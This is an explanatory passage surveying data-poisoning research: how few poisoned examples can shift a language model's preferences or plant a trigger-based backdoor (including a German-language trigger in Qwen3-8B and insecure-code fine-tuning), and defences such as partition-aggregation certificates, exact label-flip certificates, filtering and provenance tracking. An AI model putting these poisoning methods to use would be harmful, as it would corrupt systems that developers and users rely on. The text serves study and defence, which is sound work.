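A backdoor is a favourable case for the attacker because it leaves ordinary outputs unchanged. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a change that needs no trigger and is closer to the effect of an added point. They mixed short texts that favoured one company over a competitor into the pretraining data, then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the first company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Each experiment repeated 40 texts until they made up a chosen share of the tokens.

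They fixed the share, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so we can estimate the number of poisoned tokens. The table compares runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but shares that differ by a factor of ten. The last column shows the difference from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model size (weights) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
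|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

In the first and third pairs, the shift is about the same despite the tenfold difference in share. In the second pair, the run with the lower share has a clearly smaller shift. At a fixed share of 0.001 per cent, the shift grows from 3.0 points for the smallest model to 11.2 for the largest, while the number of poisoned tokens grows twentyfold. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the shift better than their share does, until the shift levels off at around 20 points. But the larger model in each pair might learn more from each example, so this comparison is weaker than one at a fixed model size.

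Ordinary web text may rarely contain direct comparisons of the kind that Graf and colleagues tested. If so, most of it would do nothing to counteract the change, even where it mentions these companies.

After later fine-tuning on clean data, at a share of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest kept about 14 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. This may be because clean chat data affect how a model answers ordinary questions, including comparisons of companies, but do not contain the backdoor's trigger. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two also differ in their fine-tuning data and in how they measure the effect.

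### Overall quality depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has all the clean data working against the change. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a share ε of the pretraining tokens with random poison and compared each model with a clean one that had the same design and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

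Δ = C·εᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and with the length of training. If they stayed fixed, a constant number of poisoned tokens would do less and less damage as the corpus grew, because its share would approach zero.

In the first calculation, a small share ε of added points shifts the slope in proportion to ε, and the loss on the clean points grows with the square of that shift, which suggests that the damage grows like ε². Halder and colleagues prove much more generally that the damage normally grows this way if the loss functions are smooth enough and the clean optimum is a minimum with no flat directions.

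To explain the other exponents, they analyze a regression problem in which rare, extreme inputs carry much of the useful information. The probability that an input's squared size exceeds t falls like t^(−q). The learner clips extreme values. Stricter clipping limits the poison's influence but also discards useful information, and the best compromise depends on ε. The resulting exponent is q/(q + 2) if the numbers of weights and samples grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful relative to the weights.

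For q = 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Reducing the poisoned share tenfold then reduces the damage by a factor of 4.6 in the first case and 32 in the second, compared with 100 under the square law, so removing most of the poison may help less than the square law suggests. Halder and colleagues link this regression problem to language models through a hypothesis about how finite training time limits what a model learns. They support the hypothesis with numerical evidence but do not prove it.

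### Clean data that make the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data strengthen the effect, rather than weakening it or leaving it unchanged as assumed so far. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on a model's outputs can pass on its habits. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, the original model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others.

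Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer training doesn't explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues marked 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network labelled 9.8 per cent of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

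Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. All poisoned examples contain both, so they don't determine which feature should produce the behavior. A penalty on the weights favours the task feature, because it is larger and can produce the same output with a smaller weight. Clean examples contain the task without the behavior, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The strength of the learned response to the trigger is

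L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express the penalty as equivalent numbers of examples without the behavior.

With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 without any clean examples. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76, close to the limit of 0.77 for unlimited clean data. That limit, 1/(1 + c/n_p), depends only on the number of poisoned examples and has the same form as k/(k + λ) in the calculation with a penalty on the total loss. The same share of poisoned examples can give very different values of L. When 30 per cent are poisoned, L is 0.81 in a set of 30,000 but only 0.125 in a set of 1,000.

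As the regression predicts, the experiments showed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the response. Once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, more clean data reduced the effect again. The regression doesn't explain this, or why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the response from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

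Clarke and colleagues cite earlier results that suggest the share decides. Rando and Tramèr (2023) could not install a universal backdoor through human preference data when less than about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) nearly stopped a model from picking up a habit through unrelated text by taking 25 per cent of the text from a model without the habit. The second result fits the first calculation if nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two sources, because the clean examples then train the model directly against the habit. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tested.

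### Fine-tuning sets and the small-data theorems

In a small fine-tuning set, the effect of the number of altered examples is hard to separate from the effect of their share. Ten altered examples make up 1 per cent of a set of 1,000, and each is repeated if training makes several passes through the set. In a pretraining corpus of billions of documents, the same ten examples would be a far smaller share than any tested in the studies above.

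In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had used ten fine-tuning examples to make an openly available model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The work took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars, and larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones. This shows that such a change is possible, but it is not evidence that ten is a threshold or that clean data make no difference, because the report doesn't include the size of the fine-tuning set, a success rate or a comparison with other numbers of examples.

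Small fine-tuning sets resemble the data sets in Holzmüller and Steinwart's theorem more than pretraining sets do. In a small fine-tuning set, as in the theorem's data sets, a few examples can make up a noticeable share of the data without looking unusual, and the clean examples leave much of the function undetermined.

The mechanisms differ, however. The theorem's added points worsen a newly initialized network's fit to the clean data. In fine-tuning, the model already computes a complicated function and learns an additional response from the altered examples. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models still behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

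The theorem also depends on plain gradient descent and on labels that satisfy an exact equation. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary text, not computed to satisfy such an equation. The choice of optimizer could also reverse the outcome. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the response with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, but never with plain stochastic gradient descent. The network in the theorem stays stuck however long it trains on the same data, whereas further training on clean examples often weakens or removes what a fine-tuned model learned from a few altered ones.

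## What can be guaranteed when some training points are hostile

Further training on clean examples helps only if the developer knows which examples are clean. A developer who doesn't know may still be able to produce a certificate, which is a proof that a limited number of hostile points, wherever they are, could not have changed a given prediction.

### What a certificate guarantees

Let A(S, x) be the class that a training procedure A, run on the data set S, predicts for the input x. A certificate of size r proves that

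A(S′, x) = A(S, x) for every data set S′ that differs from S by at most r points.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts insertions and deletions of training points. Adding a point is one change, and altering a point is two, because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one. Other certificates cover only changed labels, and each flipped label is one change.

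The definition treats S and S′ alike, so it applies even though a developer usually has only a data set that may already contain hostile points. If this set differs from the unknown clean one by at most r points, training on the clean data would have given a certified input the same class. That class may still be wrong, so studies report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose prediction is both correct and certified.

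A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that r changes to the training data could alter. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a method complete if it also certifies every prediction that r changes could not alter. Many methods are sound but incomplete, so a low certified number can mean either a fragile model or a weak proof.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

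Levine and Feizi's method, partition aggregation, has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training point to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k.
2. The developer trains one network on each part, with the points in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Each network classifies the new input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

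The rule that assigns each point to a part must depend only on that point. If the developer instead assigned points to the parts in turn, following file order, inserting a single point at the front would move all the others into different parts and could change every network.

An added point enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 50 networks vote 32 to 18. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 14 by two, so seven added points can at most produce a 25-25 tie. The prediction survives seven added points if ties go to the original winner, and six otherwise. This holds regardless of how the networks learn or how extreme the added points and their labels are.

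The drawback is that each network is trained on only a fraction of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
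|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but makes each network less accurate. On the digits, the first effect is stronger. On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 parts lowers both the accuracy and the certified number. Even with 50 parts, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, whereas a single network trained on all the images reaches about 95 per cent.

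If the attacker can change labels but not images, every network can use features learned from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, this improved version certified robustness to 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 at an accuracy of 89.0 per cent.

Splitting a small data set into many parts leaves each network few points to train on. With 100 points in 50 parts, each network gets two points on average. Assigning the points uniformly at random leaves about seven parts empty, and if two classes are equally common, about half of the networks with exactly two points get points from only one class. With ten parts, each network gets ten points on average, but even a unanimous vote is then guaranteed to hold against only five added points, or four if ties go against the winner.

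For regression, the median of the k outputs can replace the vote. With 15 networks, the three points from Holzmüller and Steinwart's lemma could change at most three outputs, so the median would stay between the fifth-lowest and the eleventh-lowest of the clean outputs. This bound is useful only if networks trained on a fifteenth of the data learn roughly the right curve.

Partition aggregation also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection assumes the trigger has no effect on networks trained on clean data. In bagging, a related method, each network learns from an independently drawn random sample, so one hostile point can enter several samples, and the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

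### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence can do fundamentally better than partition aggregation. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make any learner do no better than guessing on that input by adding and removing on the order of N/n points in a training set of N.

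Suppose two distributions call for different predictions. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell the distributions apart, and that an attacker can make N samples from one look exactly like N samples from the other by changing δN points on average. If δ is 0.01, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 samples, and an attacker can hide the difference in 1,000 samples by changing about 10 of them.

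Wang and colleagues prove the same scaling for three kinds of task:

- In instance memorization, each of m possible inputs has its own label, unrelated to the others. A learner needs on the order of m samples before it is likely to have seen a given input. A training set of N contains about N/m copies of that input, and an attacker who changes their labels leaves nothing to learn from.
- In bijection uncovering, the inputs fall into k known groups, and the learner only has to find out which of k labels belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k samples, and changing a share of about 1/k of the data prevents it.
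- In the third task, each of k classes is a normally distributed cloud of points with the same spread in every direction. An input almost as close to the centre of a second class as to its own needs more clean samples, and the attacker needs proportionally fewer changes.

The conjecture implies that partition aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. If each part contains about n points, most of the networks are right, and the vote tolerates a constant fraction of N/n changes. Learners that need less data should then tolerate more hostile points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, better data augmentation let the networks for CIFAR-10 reach the same accuracy with half the images. The data could then be split into twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the certified number. On the traffic signs, the number more than tripled. These results support the claim that data efficiency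 helps, but they cannot rule out a better defence.

The conjecture also suggests that whether the number or the share of hostile points matters depends on the input. For an ordinary input, n stays fixed as the training set grows, so the tolerable number of hostile points grows with N, and their share matters. If the clean data have little bearing on an input, as with a rare trigger phrase, n may be nearly as large as N, and a small number of hostile points is enough to change the prediction however large the training set is.

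In a small data set, N is close to n for almost every input. If a task needs 100 clean records and the developer has 300, N/n is 3. The conjecture doesn't fix the constant, so the number of hostile points a defence can tolerate could be somewhat higher or lower than 3, but under the conjecture no defence can make it large. This limit applies only to the best possible defence. Holzmüller and Steinwart's network fails for a different reason, since other learners could fit the same eight points exactly.

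### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Partition aggregation certifies a vote among many networks. Certifying a single network requires working out how changes to the data affect its training. The neural tangent kernel makes this possible for very wide networks, because it determines what they learn.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to check whether any permitted set of label flips would change a network's prediction. It uses the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with a certain loss computes the same function as a support vector machine with the tangent kernel. The support vector machine's training problem is convex, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution completely. Adding the attacker's choice of labels as yes-or-no variables turns the check into a mixed-integer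 linear program. The answer is exact for infinite width. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from the infinite-width network's output by at most about ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches one as w grows.

The tested networks classify the nodes of a graph. One data set came from the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a collection of research papers linked by citations, with ten labelled papers per class. For 50 test papers, the table shows the average share of predictions that stay the same under the worst choice of flips.

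| Network | 1 of 20 labels flipped | 2 flipped | 3 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the citations (GCN) | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| The same without the ReLU (SGC) | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Ignores the citations (MLP) | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

These figures assume one set of flips for all 50 papers. If the attacker can choose different flips for each paper, no prediction can be certified against four flips. With one common set of four flips, more than 40 per cent of the predictions still hold for the graph networks whose results Sabanayagam and colleagues plot. An attacker who targets a single prediction is therefore much harder to guard against than one who wants to lower overall accuracy.

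Solving the program can take exponential time, which limits the method to a few hundred labelled points. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, remove this limit for networks with strong enough regularization. Every training point then has the same weight in the support vector machine, whatever its label, and the prediction becomes the sign of

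y₁Q₁ + … + yₙQₙ,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and Qᵢ is the kernel's measure of similarity between training point i and the new input. The best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. For example, if the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, their sum is 9. One flip lowers it to 3 and a second to −3, so the prediction survives one flip but not two.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combine such certificates with partition aggregation. The original proof assumes that a single flipped label can change a network's vote. If changing some votes takes 20 flips, the ensemble can tolerate more flips than that proof guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the certificate for one strongly regularized model covered a median of 219 flips with 10 parts but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the certificate for another covered 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data into small parts loses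 some of the robustness that such a model already has. This is encouraging for small data sets, which cannot be split into many parts.

The network in the CIFAR-10 result had no nonlinear activation and worked on features from a previously trained network, so it was essentially a linear model. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 networks certified more flips, 392, on the same images by a slightly stricter measure. These certificates cover only flipped labels. An earlier tangent-kernel method by Gosch and colleagues covers altered inputs, but none of these methods covers added points such as those in the three-point construction.

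### Bounds carried through gradient descent

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval for every weight that contains all the values an attacker could have produced so far in training. At each step, the method bounds the gradient over all weights in these intervals and all permitted changes to the current batch, then updates both ends of each interval. After training, it bounds the worst prediction that any weights in the intervals could give. If the attacker can add arbitrary points, training also has to clip each example's gradient, because otherwise a single point could move the weights by any amount.

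The method works for networks of ordinary width and any gradient-based optimizer. Sosnin and colleagues applied it to data on energy consumption, medical images and autonomous driving. Its weakness is that the intervals can grow much faster than the real range of the weights.

This already happens with the line f(x) = wx and the clean points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Suppose training minimizes half the squared error, starting at w = 0 with a step size of 0.05, and the attacker can change one label by up to 1. The total gradient is 14w − 14, and the attacker can shift it by at most 3. After one step, w lies between 0.55 and 0.85. With further training, the real range settles between about 0.79 and 1.21, a width of about 0.43.

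The interval method gives a much wider interval. It subtracts the largest gradient in the interval from the lower end and the smallest from the upper end, although each of these gradients belongs to a different value of w. Every step therefore multiplies the width by 1.7 and adds 0.3, giving 0.3 after one step, 0.81 after two and 5.66 after five, so the interval soon includes both rising and falling lines.

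Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the same problem in networks, where the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. In a 2025 paper, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues obtain tighter bounds through mixed-integer programming, which takes more computation.

### Why outlier checks can miss the added points

Certificates leave the hostile points in the data. A developer may prefer to find and remove them, and statisticians have two standard measures for this. The residual is the difference between a point's label and the fitted line. The leverage is how strongly a point's own label pulls the line towards it, and for a line with an intercept it equals

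1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average input and the sum runs over all n points.

In the eight-point data set with two peaks, the least-squares line through all the points is flat at 0.5, so every residual is 0.5 or −0.5 and none stands out. The added points at ±4 have the highest leverage, 0.39, but a common rule flags only points with more than twice the average leverage, and that cutoff is 0.5 here.

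Filtering each side separately works even worse. On the right, the added point (4, 1) is only 0.2 from the fitted line, while the clean points (2, 1) and (3, 0) are each 0.6 away. The wide network learns the same line, so a filter that removes the points with the highest training loss would remove these two clean points and keep the added one. Predicting each point from the other three doesn't help, because the absolute error is 0.67 at the added point and 0.86 at each of the two clean ones.

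The added points pass the filter because the construction makes them fit the line the network learns. More generally, an attacker who knows a filter's limits can choose points that stay within them and still do damage. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note, citing Koh and colleagues (2022), that heuristic defences, including filters that remove suspicious points, have failed against attacks adapted to them. Filters are still worth using because they catch careless attacks and honest mistakes, and in a large data set they force an attacker to use less extreme points.

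### Filtering that starts from verified examples

A filter can do better if someone has already confirmed a few hostile points. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from only 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes) and two are poisoned. A network trained on a different data set turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and the filter compares these lists. It scores each remaining image by averaging the verified images' values (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), with much more weight on similar images, and removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The filter fits no parameters to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit them.

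The training set had 50,000 images, 500 of which had been slightly altered to make the classifier mislabel one chosen test image. In every setting, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It cut the attacks' success rate from as much as 100 per cent to between 0 and 5 per cent. Between 35 and 51 per cent of the images it removed were clean, but it never removed more than 2 per cent of the data. Classification accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

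The filter worked less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only half of the poisoned images, though this still cut the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 per cent. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut success rates from around 90 per cent to between 13 and 46 per cent.

The method depends on someone finding the first two poisoned images. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86 per cent of images with changes of this kind. The filter also wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 images, up from about 200, when the verified clean images were chosen at random rather than balanced across the clean classes. An attacker who knows the method could try to make the poisoned images resemble the verified clean ones.

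### Could a few observations reverse the conclusion?

A developer who doesn't know whether any training points are hostile can still check whether a result depends on only a few points. In 2020, Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed such a check for statistical analyses. It uses influence functions to estimate how far dropping each observation would move the result towards a different conclusion, such as an effect of the opposite sign. It then ranks the observations by these estimates and adds up the largest until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion. The analyst then repeats the analysis without those observations. The three researchers found that dropping less than 1 per cent of the sample was enough to overturn a result in several published economic studies.

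If the conclusion reverses in the repeated analysis, it depended on those few observations. The check can miss such a set, however, because its estimates are approximate. In the earlier example with the added point (4, −11), the influence function predicts a negative slope whichever single point one drops, but dropping the added point makes the slope positive.

With a few hundred records and a simple model, one can refit the model instead of estimating the effect of leaving records out. For 300 records, leaving out each one takes 300 fits, and leaving out each pair takes 44,850. For larger groups, there are soon too many to test them all, and the approximation is then useful for choosing which ones to try.

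The check finds influential observations, which may be legitimate. It measures only the effect of dropping points already in the data, whereas a certificate also covers points an attacker might add.

### Training on a few hundred records

At this size, knowing where each record came from is probably the best protection, because neither voting nor filtering can reliably counter a handful of hostile points. The developer should log each record's source, date and any later changes. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning, where appropriate. After a postponement (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

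Provenance also makes partition aggregation more useful. If the rule assigns whole sources to parts instead of single records, a hostile source can change only one vote, however many records it supplies. For example, 300 records from 12 hospitals could form six parts of two hospitals each. A unanimous vote would then survive two hostile hospitals, or three if the tie-breaking rule favors the original winner. The argument is the same as for single points, but the guarantee fails if one attacker can pose as several sources.

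Retraining without one source at a time, and then without one record at a time, also helps. If only one source is hostile, one of these models is trained without any of its records. A large change in the learned function shows which data to inspect, but it doesn't prove that the omitted record is hostile. For example, on the right side of the eight-point set, leaving out the added point breaks the intercept condition, but so does leaving out either of the clean points (1, 0) and (2, 1).

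Training from several random starting weights shows how much of the result is due to chance. If the predictions differ widely, the data do not determine them well. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine them, since a wide network with zero starting biases gets stuck on the eight-point set from almost every start. Some of the runs should therefore use a different kind of initialization, such as random biases.

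Comparing the network with a simple model can reveal this failure. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines fits all eight points exactly, while the network's training loss stays at 0.1. A network with thousands of units that fits its training data worse than this has a training problem, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. With one or two input variables, plotting the learned function against the points is enough to reveal the problem.

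A test on separate, trusted records is also necessary, but it is imprecise when there are few records. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 60 test records has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so a moderate drop could go unnoticed.

Good test accuracy also does little to rule out a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to 5 to 20 per cent of their training images and gave those images the same wrong label. All three of their simple models then assigned that label to at least 96.7 per cent of test images with the square. On handwritten digits, accuracy on unmarked images never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy even when a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, but it learned the backdoor as readily as the others. Comparing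 a model with a simple one trained on the same records would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.
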